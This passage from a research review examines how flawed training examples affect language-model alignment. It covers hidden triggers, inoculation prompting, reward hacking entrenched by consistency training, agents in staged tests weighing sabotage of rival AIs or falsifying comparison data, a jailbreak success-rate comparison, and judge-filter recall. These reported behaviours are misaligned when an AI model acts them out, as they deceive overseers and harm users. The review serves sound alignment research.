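Alignment tests usually ask short, general questions without a system prompt. After a developer mixes in good data or trains the model further on it, these questions resemble the good data much more than the flawed data, so they test the model where it is most likely to behave well. TruthfulQA has the same weakness. A wider range of tests helps, but the Anthropic model's results show that a test must cover the right kind of situation. *Conditional misalignment* warns that a developer who doesn't know what the flawed data looked like is unlikely to guess the cue that triggers the bad behavior.

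Developers who generate their own alignment data know its topics, templates and system prompts. They can therefore put ordinary test questions into each template, or add each recurring system prompt, and compare the answers with the original model's under the same conditions. For the recipes, this would have meant asking general questions with a reference to fish, which is how the researchers found the problem. The method can't reveal cues that the developer hasn't noticed, such as a phrasing habit that only one generator has.

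Rare misbehaviour also takes many answers to detect. If 4.3% of answers under a cue are misaligned, as with the question about the maritime industry, about 70 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 0.41%, the rate that remained after 10,000 good conversations, it takes about 730. A developer would need about 36,500 answers to test all 50 templates to that standard.

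## When flawed examples help training

Some flawed examples improve a model, and developers sometimes keep them on purpose. Toxic text can teach a model to recognise toxicity, which makes the toxicity easier to remove later. A wrong answer next to a right one shows the model what to avoid. A developer can also mark an example as bad so that the model doesn't copy it in ordinary use, and some examples have enough useful content to outweigh their errors. Each benefit depends on what the developer knows or does about the flaw, so it doesn't extend to flaws that filtering missed.

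### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an internet forum with a lot of abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text the same and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the datasets grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each dataset.

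At first, the toxic posts made the model more toxic. The researchers had each model continue 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, and an automated tool scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. With 10% toxic text, the score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on Toxigen, a set of texts about minority groups, and from 31.2 to 46.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to provoke abuse.

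The order reversed when the researchers steered the models. To steer a model, they found a direction in its internal activity that separates toxic text from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from toxicity as the model wrote. With weak steering, the clean model scored 36.3 on Toxigen and the model with 10% toxic text scored 16.3. With strong steering, they scored 19.8 and 2.6. Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering hardly did.

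After steering, toxicity was lowest in the model trained on 10% toxic text. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's. The researchers also tried ordinary instruction fine-tuning and DPO preference training in place of steering. The table shows the toxicity scores.

| Toxic text in pretraining | DPO, Toxigen | DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts | Fine-tuning, Toxigen | Fine-tuning, Real Toxicity Prompts |
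|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 28.0 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 | 38.4 | 26.2 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 | 38.2 | 26.4 |

The benefit peaked at 10–15% toxic text. It was large with DPO, which more than halved the score on Real Toxicity Prompts, but only about two points with ordinary fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues explain this by noting that a network has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions, so the directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary, pushing the model ten units away from toxicity would also push it eight units away from medical vocabulary. In a toy network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, the overlap of a rare pattern with the others fell as the researchers added examples of it. Clean web text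 contains little toxicity, so a model trained on it may store the concept poorly. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity detected toxic text about one point more accurately after training with 25% toxic data. The average gain was small, but the number of parts of the network where these classifiers were very accurate grew, and steering uses only the 30 parts where they work best.

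The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. The attack combined each of 200 harmful requests with an optimised string of characters. Under strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained with 10% toxic text. That difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

These results don't mean that a developer can leave a few bad answers in an alignment dataset. At 10%, the toxic text amounted to about two billion tokens, whereas the flawed examples left after filtering may number in the hundreds. The toxic text also came first, and the benefit appeared only after a later step that trained the model against toxicity. The stories of misbehaving AIs that Tice and colleagues used also came early, and they did no lasting harm. Flawed examples in fine-tuning data come late, and there may be no further step to remove what they teach.

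### Wrong solutions as a contrast

Fine-tuning on a wrong solution makes the model more likely to produce it. Preference training and reinforcement learning can also make outputs less likely, so a wrong solution is useful there if it is labeled as wrong.

Suppose a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 10% off the reduced price. One solution multiplies 0.8 by 0.9 and correctly finds that the customer pays 72% of the original price. Another adds the discounts and gets 70%. If both solutions open with the same words, that opening has the same probability in each. DPO compares the probabilities of the two solutions, so the opening cancels out and training acts only on the part where they differ. Training on the right solution alone would make all of its words more likely, including the ones that don't matter.

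*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) reports an eightfold gain in efficiency when language models learned mathematical reasoning from synthetic data that included incorrect solutions.

Mathematics suits this method because a developer can check a final answer against a known one, so the labels are nearly always right. The power-grid architect's question has no answer key, so a judge has to decide which of two answers is worse. If the judge always makes the same mistake, the model learns the wrong lesson from the contrast.

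### Marking bad examples

A developer can also attach a mark to each bad example. Li and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that do this during pretraining. One adds a toxicity score to each text, and the other adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. Users then prompt the model with the mark for harmless text. The model's toxicity on Toxigen fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with the scores and to 19.0 with the sentences, but on Real Toxicity Prompts it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

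Inoculation prompting applies the idea to fine-tuning. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to each flawed example, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. A likely reason this works is that the instruction already makes the bad answer more probable. In terms of the persona explanation, the instruction already elicits the reckless character, so training does less to make that character more common in ordinary answers.

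*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. The trained models did not show general misalignment when they had no system prompt, or one that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. But they had still learned the behaviour. The system prompt "You are evil" brought it out easily, and prompts that only mentioned writing code, whether insecure or secure, brought it out to some degree.

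*Conditional misalignment* reports that innocent prompts can have the same effect. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers under system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers when there was no system prompt. But the rate was close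 to 100% when the system prompt contained the instruction, and it was also substantial under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A differently worded instruction worked much better, with the persona returning only under prompts very close to that wording. The result therefore depends on details that a developer would find hard to predict.

The model that writes the data also matters. The same researchers trained GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned under that instruction, compared with 21.6% when Qwen3-32B had written them. After training on its own data, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers under similar but harmless prompts. In a related test, training Qwen3-32B on its own data didn't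 help, so this isn't a reliable fix. Including the reasoning behind each answer in the training data also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

An inoculation prompt can therefore become a trigger, which clean data may strengthen, as Clarke and colleagues found.

### Clean examples next to marked ones

If every training example has the inoculation prompt, training never shows the model how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called stratified inoculation prompting. The method suits datasets in which most examples teach both something useful and something harmful, so a strict filter would leave very little.

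They tested it in six set-ups, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each set-up paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one:

- introducing oneself, with flattery of the user
- answering in French, with writing everything in capitals
- a confident tone, with a poetic style
- historical context, with dangerous advice on extreme sports
- technical terms, with harmful financial advice
- support for making decisions, with dangerous medical advice

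Each training run had about 5,000 examples, of which only 5% (250) were clean. The method repeats each clean example five times, so that clean examples make up a quarter of the run, and gives them varied prompts that don't ask for the bad behaviour. The remaining examples are flawed and carry the inoculation prompt.

Leakage is how strongly the unwanted trait appears under prompts that don't ask for it, scored from 0 to 100. The stratified method produced less leakage than ordinary inoculation in all six set-ups. For example, it lowered leakage from 79.1 to 28.6 for harmful financial advice and from 21.0 to 14.1 for poetic style. It also lowered general misalignment, which the table shows as the percentage of harmful answers to 48 general questions.

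| Training | Financial advice | Extreme-sports advice | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| 95% flawed examples, no inoculation | 76.0 | 33.9 | 59.9 |
| The same examples, all inoculated | 28.5 | 11.0 | 29.3 |
| Stratified inoculation | 12.6 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| Clean examples only | 17.4 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

The stratified method did about as well as training on clean examples alone. This is less impressive for financial advice, because clean data also raised the rate well above the original model's, and only about a fifth of the answers after clean training were coherent enough to count.

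Anyone who asks for the behaviour can still get it. The model trained on French and capitals still wrote almost entirely in capitals when given the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues were able to restrict this further by training the model to respond to the prompt only when it came with a password. A company could then strip the password from its users' requests.

### What a flawed example teaches besides its flaw

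The same experiments show how much useful content the flawed examples had. The researchers also trained models on only the 250 clean examples that a strict filter would have left. In the financial set-up, the score for using technical terms was 34.2 after one pass through these examples, compared with 80.1 for the stratified method and 83.1 for a full set of distinct clean examples. The scores for historical context, in the same order, were 40.0, 83.0 and 81.9. For self-introductions, the 250 clean examples alone were enough.

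Repeating the 250 clean examples about twenty times recovered much of the loss, but it damaged the model trained on financial advice. Of its 600 test answers, 287 failed a basic validity check. So the flawed examples were worth keeping for their wanted content, though in this set-up they also led to more leakage of harmful financial advice, which was 28.6 with the stratified method and only 9.5 after one pass through the small clean set.

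A model may also learn to produce the useful content only when the mark is present. In the set-up with French and capitals, a model trained only on flawed, inoculated examples scored 53 for French without the instruction. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the data with clean examples whose answers were neither French nor in capitals, that score fell to about 2, the same as before training, although 90% of the training answers were still in French. When the clean answers were in French, the score was between 61 and 69. The explanation that Clarke and colleagues gave for the bird names fits here too, because the model learned from the contrast to associate French, as well as capitals, with the instruction. Developers who use flawed examples for their form therefore need some clean examples that show the same form.

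### Labels from a weaker model

One puzzling result suggests that worse labels can work better. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model on its own answers, chosen or revised so that the model agrees with itself. They first trained models to misbehave, including by reward hacking, and then applied these methods to them.

One test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained to cheat. Some of the training answers it had written itself were replaced with answers from either another 8-billion-parameter Llama model or a much stronger one with 70 billion parameters. The table shows the reported change in reward hacking, averaged over five methods.

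| Answers replaced | By the 8-billion model | By the 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

Africa and Mani call this result counterintuitive and offer only hypotheses to explain it. The weaker model's answers may have added useful variety, or they may have been closer to what the model being trained would write. Africa and Mani suggest that labels from a weaker model may be preferable when label quality is uncertain.

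There are good reasons to be cautious about that advice. Both columns describe the same condition when no answers are replaced, yet they differ by more than five points there, so smaller differences in the table could be noise. The units are also unclear, because the paper gives a starting rate of 22.78%, which could not fall by 39 percentage points. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether the smaller model had been tuned to follow instructions. The test covered only one model and one misbehaviour. In a separate test on models with 70 billion parameters, the consistency methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs.

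It is also doubtful that the weaker labels were flawed in the way that mattered. The smaller model had never learned to cheat, unlike the model whose answers it replaced, so its answers may have been worse overall but contained less reward hacking. This doesn't explain why the stronger model's answers worked so badly, since that model hadn't learned to cheat either.

### Flawed examples mistaken for clean ones

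Flawed examples left after filtering are neither marked as flawed nor labeled as worse than another answer. There are usually too few of them to teach a concept, and any useful form they have is already present in the clean examples around them. The stratified method can directly test the effect of such examples, because a developer who uses it has to sort the data and will sort some of it wrongly.

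Dymkiewicz and colleagues made these mistakes on purpose. They had a clean and a flawed answer to every request, so they could swap one for the other without changing anything else. In one version, they put flawed answers among the clean examples, where the prompt didn't ask for bad behaviour. In another, they put clean answers among the inoculated examples. The table shows how much average leakage over the six set-ups changed from the 22.4 points measured without errors.

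| Share of each group swapped | Flawed answers mistaken for clean | Clean answers mistaken for flawed | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +7.3 | −0.7 | +4.7 |
| 25% | +21.4 | −1.5 | +15.4 |
| 50% | +36.5 | −2.3 | +29.7 |

Mistaking flawed answers for clean ones raised leakage at every rate tested. At 50%, leakage rose in all six set-ups, by 25 to 46 points. Mistaking clean answers for flawed ones made little difference, and the small changes at 5% and 25% could be due to chance.

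The asymmetry is stronger than the table suggests, because the two groups differ in size. Swapping 5% of the clean group changed only 12 distinct examples, each repeated five times, or 60 of about 5,000 training positions. Swapping 5% of the inoculated group changed about 188 positions. Leakage also rose fastest at first, by about 1.5 points for each percentage point of flawed answers up to 5%, and by about 0.7 points between 5% and 25%.

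A clean answer under the inoculation prompt is nearly harmless because it shows the model behaving well even when the instruction asks for the opposite. This weakens the link between the instruction and the bad behaviour. The researchers found that the unwanted trait under the inoculation prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers under that prompt, while the models kept almost all of the wanted trait. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore treat it as flawed and inoculate it. When most of the data is flawed, the judge must be very strict about which examples it passes as clean. Here, 12 flawed answers among 250 clean ones would mean the judge had passed only about one in 400 of the flawed examples.

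The errors were random, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues point out that a real classifier may make systematic ones, such as missing subtle cases or misjudging a whole subject. Systematic errors would probably do more harm on the subjects they affect. On the other hand, the 12 flawed answers were in a dataset with thousands of marked examples of the same behaviour. The model had learned the behaviour thoroughly from those, and the unmarked answers may only have had to show that it also applied without the instruction. A mostly clean dataset would not contain those marked examples, so the seven-point rise probably overstates the effect 12 scattered flaws would have there.

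## Whether small curated datasets beat larger noisy ones

A developer who doesn't trust a filter's borderline decisions can keep only the examples it rates highest. Two papers from 2023 suggested that this does little harm. In both, a small, carefully chosen dataset produced a better assistant than the 52,000 unfiltered examples in Alpaca, which Stanford University researchers had generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Careful selection removes errors, but it also makes the dataset smaller, changes its mix of subjects and usually favours one style of answer. Any of these other effects could explain the improvement.

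### The two founding papers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 more themselves and added 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of an equally large model trained on the full Alpaca dataset. The results were much the same when GPT-4 was the judge.

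The rival products date from April 2023, and the workers still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge that the people who wrote test prompts had been in contact with those who wrote training prompts. Even so, the result was strong for 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues explain it with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which style to answer in. If so, a few good examples would be enough to teach that style.

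*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic filter instead. ChatGPT scored each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples for accuracy from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this subset and on the full dataset. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 730 test prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and preferred the models trained on the subset. Three people judged 160 of the prompts and also preferred the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the subset, which had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses.

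Unlike the main LIMA comparison, this study had a control for size. The researchers also trained models on about 9,000 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, and the filtered subset beat them. So the improvement didn't come from the smaller total alone. But the filter's advantage was smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and the full dataset did best there:

| Training data | MMLU score, 7 billion parameters | MMLU score, 13 billion parameters |
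|---|---|---|
| About 9,000 random examples | 36.9 | 45.0 |
| 9,229 filtered examples | 38.8 | 46.1 |
| All 52,002 examples | 40.9 | 47.9 |

With dataset size held equal, filtering raised the smaller model's score by 1.9 points. Putting back all the rejected examples, which included many errors, raised it by another 2.1 points.

More filtered examples still gave better results, even though the paper's title describes a better model trained with fewer data. When Chen and colleagues trained on random samples of 3,000 and 6,000 filtered examples and on all 9,000, the largest set did best on all four test sets. It took about 6,000 examples to match the model trained on the full Alpaca dataset.

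### Untangling errors, size, variety and style

Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the training data's size, variety and quality, using a 7-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT graded each trained model's answers for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6.

LIMA tested the effect of size by training on larger and larger samples of its filtered Stack Exchange data. A sixteenfold increase brought no improvement, which conflicts with the gains that Chen and colleagues saw up to 9,000 examples. The Stack Exchange answers were long, about 500 tokens on average, so a small sample may already have contained all that the model could learn about style. The six-point rating scale may also have missed differences that show up when a judge compares two answers directly.

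To test the effect of variety, LIMA compared training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers with training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, all of which answer "how to" questions. The more varied Stack Exchange data did significantly better, though the researchers note that the two sources differ in other ways too. Kutasov and colleagues have cleaner evidence from reinforcement learning. They left users' requests unchanged but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never needed, but the model's behaviour in staged ethical tests improved faster, by a small but significant margin.

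Variety isn't always an advantage. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about compassion for animals were more repetitive than their questions and answers, but worked much better. However, the model learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents and only 0.19 million tokens of answers, although the two datasets had about the same number of examples. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of dataset size. LIMA's 1,000 examples came to about 750,000 tokens.

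To test the effect of data quality, Zhou and colleagues trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered answers scored 0.5 points higher. This is the paper's closest test of removing errors at a fixed dataset size, but the filter mostly checked form. It required answers to be 1,200 to 4,096 characters long and rejected those written in the first person or referring to other answers. The only criterion related to correctness was a score of at least ten from the site's users.

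### Longer answers and random choice

Choosing examples by length alone, without checking for errors, can work better than choosing them for quality, which suggests that curation doesn't help only by removing errors. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model beat one trained on LIMA's hand-picked examples in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%. It also beat one trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had scored highest.

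Most of the longest examples scored only 3.5 for accuracy, so the AlpaGasus filter would have rejected them. They can't all have been badly wrong, since a low score may also reflect an answer that goes off topic or leaves something out. But a strict accuracy filter would have discarded most of the data that produced the better model.

Judge models tend to prefer long answers, which could explain this result. However, the models trained on LIMA and on the longest Alpaca answers wrote answers of similar length. In a separate comparison, people who were told to ignore length preferred the model trained on the longest Alpaca answers to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgements. Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the 1,000 long answers, keeping their content but improving their structure and detail. Averaged over three base models, the rewritten set won 59.9%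 of comparisons with LIMA and lost 20.2%. Because the rewriting left the number of examples and their subjects unchanged, this result suggests that much of what people call quality is presentation.

Random selection is an even harder test, because a random subset keeps the same proportion of flawed examples as the original. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared four selection methods, including the AlpaGasus filter and choosing the longest answers, with random subsets of the same size. It used four datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 examples and tested over 60 configurations, each on four benchmarks. No method consistently beat random selection. One method was the best for choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly, a human-written dataset, but the worst for choosing 10,000.

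The choice of benchmark mattered as much as the choice of selection method. Random subsets did worst on MMLU, consistent with Chen and colleagues' result, but they caught up when Diddee and Ippolito added six other tests. On a benchmark that checks whether a model can tell which of two answers follows an instruction, models trained on the full datasets consistently beat those trained on any subset. Selection was also expensive, as scoring Alpaca with one method cost about $111, while training on all of it cost about $16.

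*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) found much the same with two newer models. When choosing 10,000 examples from large, varied datasets, no method consistently beat random selection by more than 1%. However, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) argues that such studies used datasets too small. With millions of examples to choose from, a method called RDS beat random selection, even when both used the same amount of computing.

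These results fit the earlier evidence that varied, unrelated flaws do little harm, since Alpaca's errors include irrelevant answers and mistaken facts on thousands of subjects. But these studies measured helpfulness and knowledge, and none tested whether the selected data made a model more honest or harder to misuse.

### Correct behaviour with and without good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts from which a judge model had removed every case where the agent chose the unethical option. The remaining transcripts all showed the right action in situations very similar to the test, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

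The researchers then generated the answers again with an extra instruction in the system prompt, and deleted that instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to be open about uncertainty, argue against rules the model found unjust and leave the final decision to humans. The same filter removed any transcripts in which the agent misbehaved. Training on this data reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, so the difference didn't depend on dataset size.

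Two of the published transcripts show the difference. In one, written without an instruction, the agent assesses damaged ship propellers, and staff emails suggest sabotaging a rival system. The agent lists sabotage as one item in its analysis but doesn't carry it out. In the other, written with the instruction, the agent could alter the performance data used to compare it with another system. It reasons that this would falsify records, says the comparison is unfair and decides to raise the matter through proper channels.

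Removing bad actions therefore wasn't enough. The first dataset may have been clean, and the second better because it also taught the reasons for good behaviour. Or answers that take the right action but show no concern for the reasons behind it may be subtly flawed themselves, and the judge missed this because it checked only the action. Either way, developers should instruct the judge to check the reasoning as well as the outcome.

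Kutasov and colleagues don't report a model trained on the unfiltered transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter achieved. It also gives no reason to prefer small datasets for their size alone, since enlarging the better dataset from about 29 to 85 million tokens lowered misbehaviour further, to about 1%. The dataset of advice on ethical dilemmas reached the same rate with only 3 million tokens, although its scenarios were much less like the test. It did so because of its content, especially the final rewrite of each answer.

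### The model that writes the data

If quality depends on more than the absence of errors, the model that generates the data should matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested this in a small experiment. They gave three models the same template for documents about animal welfare, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 documents from each, and scored the trained models on their test of compassionate reasoning.

| Generator | Score on the compassion test (%) |
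|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.4 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3 |

Gemini's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, but the comparison has two serious weaknesses. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so the significance tests can't show whether a second training run would give the same order. And Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both generated the winning documents and scored the answers. It may favour answers that resemble its own writing, which a model trained on its documents is likely to produce.

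Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini did better because its developers optimised it for general instruction following, while the other two models were built for reasoning or speed. They didn't test this. The template may also explain the difference. It asked for an authoritative document "with realistic statistics", which encourages the generator to invent evidence, and a model less prone to inventing it might have written documents that scored lower. The score didn't measure how many false statements the documents contained, so a filter for factual accuracy might have removed many of the documents that worked best.

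The best generator may also depend on the model being trained, as the inoculation experiments with GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B suggested. Developers can change how a generator behaves instead of replacing it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had steered a generator's internal activity away from flattery, which produced cleaner training examples than prompting, the usual method.

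### Where small datasets fall short

A small dataset can have too few examples of a skill, or none. The AlpaGasus filter discarded 88% of Alpaca's examples on four programming languages, compared with 82% of examples overall, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model showed no advantage in coding. LIMA's training data contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the user's instructions within three exchanges.

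Zhou and colleagues fixed most of this by adding 30 consistent conversations, which made up only 3% of the dataset. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Presumably 30 conversations that all had the same flaw could also have a large effect, particularly if the dataset contained no good conversations to contradict them.

Small datasets also leave a model less robust. LIMA had only 13 training examples about harmful or toxic requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 in which the user had malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. When a user planned to quiet a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food, the model recommended a drug and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues say that an adversarial prompt or unlucky sampling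 during text generation can often lead to a weak answer. Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 safety examples, far more than LIMA's 13, to substantially reduce harmful answers.

### What "less is more" implies for strict filtering

None of these comparisons changed only the number of flawed examples, even where the datasets were the same size.

| Comparison at a fixed size | Examples | What else differed |
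|---|---|---|
| Filtered and random Alpaca, Chen and colleagues | about 9,000 | Mix of subjects, and whatever else ChatGPT rewards |
| Filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues | 2,000 | Length, tone and popularity with users |
| Longest and highest-scoring Alpaca, Zhao and colleagues | 1,000 | Length and level of detail |
| Transcripts with and without an extra instruction, Kutasov and colleagues | 8,000 | Reasoning, since the filter removed bad actions from both |

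Experiments with planted flaws, such as those of Wang et al. and Dymkiewicz et al., isolate the effect of errors much better, because they replaced clean answers with flawed ones on the same subjects and kept the dataset size fixed. They show that errors can matter a great deal, but the planted answers were all wrong in harmful ways, unlike most of Alpaca's errors.

The curation studies show that a developer can discard a lot of data. A model can learn a good manner of answering from a few thousand examples, so a strict filter that removes many clean ones does little harm there, though it may reduce the model's knowledge and coding skill. The studies don't show that stricter filtering improves a model by removing errors, because models trained on long answers or random subsets often did as well.

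Shrinking a dataset also doesn't reduce the influence of its remaining flaws. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are flawed, and a developer keeps 1,000 using a rule that can't detect the flaw. About ten flawed examples remain, still 1% of the data. Small datasets usually need more training passes, and Zhou and colleagues chose versions of LIMA that had trained for five to ten. After ten passes, the model would have processed flawed examples 100 times, as often as in one pass through the full dataset. Strict selection helps only if it removes flawed examples at a higher rate than clean ones, and a judge that can't detect subtly wrong values won't do that at any threshold.

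## What a filter lets through and how to measure it

A filter's recall is the share of flawed examples it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean examples it removes. A developer who knows both rates, and how many examples were flawed before filtering, can calculate how many flawed examples reach the model.

### What one filter leaves

Suppose a developer generates N examples, of which a share p is flawed, and the filter has recall r and false-positive rate f. The filter leaves N × p × (1 − r) flawed examples and N × (1 − p) × (1 − f) clean ones. The residual share is therefore

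p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 10% of 10,000 examples are flawed, a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate leaves 100 flawed examples and 8,550 clean ones, so about 1.2% of the remaining examples are flawed. The same filter leaves the same share in a dataset of any size with the same initial flaw rate.

The table gives the residual share when the false-positive rate is 5%.

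| Flawed before filtering | Recall 50% | Recall 90% | Recall 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 22% | 5.4% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.53% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

A better generator helps about as much as a better filter. Halving the share of flawed drafts the generator produces roughly halves the share left after filtering, and so does raising the filter's recall from 90% to 95%.

False positives raise the residual share of flawed examples by removing clean ones. In the example above, a false-positive rate of 50% would leave the same 100 flawed examples in a set of 4,600, or 2.2%.

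### How many flaws model judges miss

Published error rates are easy to misread because some papers divide the missed examples by all examples instead of by the flawed ones. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked a judge model's verdicts on 270 answers. The judge had missed 26 harmful answers, which the paper reports as a false-negative rate of 9.6%, a share of all 270. The paper's other figures imply that about 194 answers were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them, a recall of about 87%.

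Another judge, used on answers from audio-language models in *SARSteer* (2025), did better. It caught 183 of the 186 answers that people considered unsafe (98%), but it also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones (14%). *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared automated safety judges on 35,508 answers and found that none was best at both tasks.

Recall also depends on the kind of flaw. Judge models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at explicit harm such as violence, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different answer style could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A filter whose recall fell from 90% to 66% would leave 3.4 times as many flawed examples.

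Filters have the lowest recall on data that contains errors but nothing harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on false versions of 12 news events. The more the model represented the true version internally after training, the more misaligned it became. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, and GPT-4o, scoring the text for harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of bad medical and financial advice. Neither filter was checking facts, so a judge with different instructions might have caught more. But a developer who measured these filters only on harmful advice would greatly overestimate their recall on false facts.

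Judges sometimes give no verdict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tested judges on human-rights violations, one judge's built-in safety filter refused to assess misaligned answers more often than others. If a pipeline keeps every example that the judge doesn't reject, those answers end up in the training data.

### Two filters in series

A developer can run a second filter on what the first one kept. If each filter misses 10% of flawed examples and their errors are independent, the two together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%.

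Different filters' errors are rarely independent, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose four fifths of the flawed examples are blatant and each of two filters catches 99% of them, while the rest are subtle and each filter catches only half. Each filter misses 10.8% overall, so multiplying the miss rates gives an estimate that 1.2% will pass both. Even if the filters' errors are independent within each group, about 5% will pass both, because a quarter of the subtle examples do.

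Filters built on similar models may also miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. When one model judged another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given them itself. A judge from the same family as the generator is therefore poorly suited to catching the generator's mistakes.

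Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make errors on the same examples. Ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The number of independent judges they were worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

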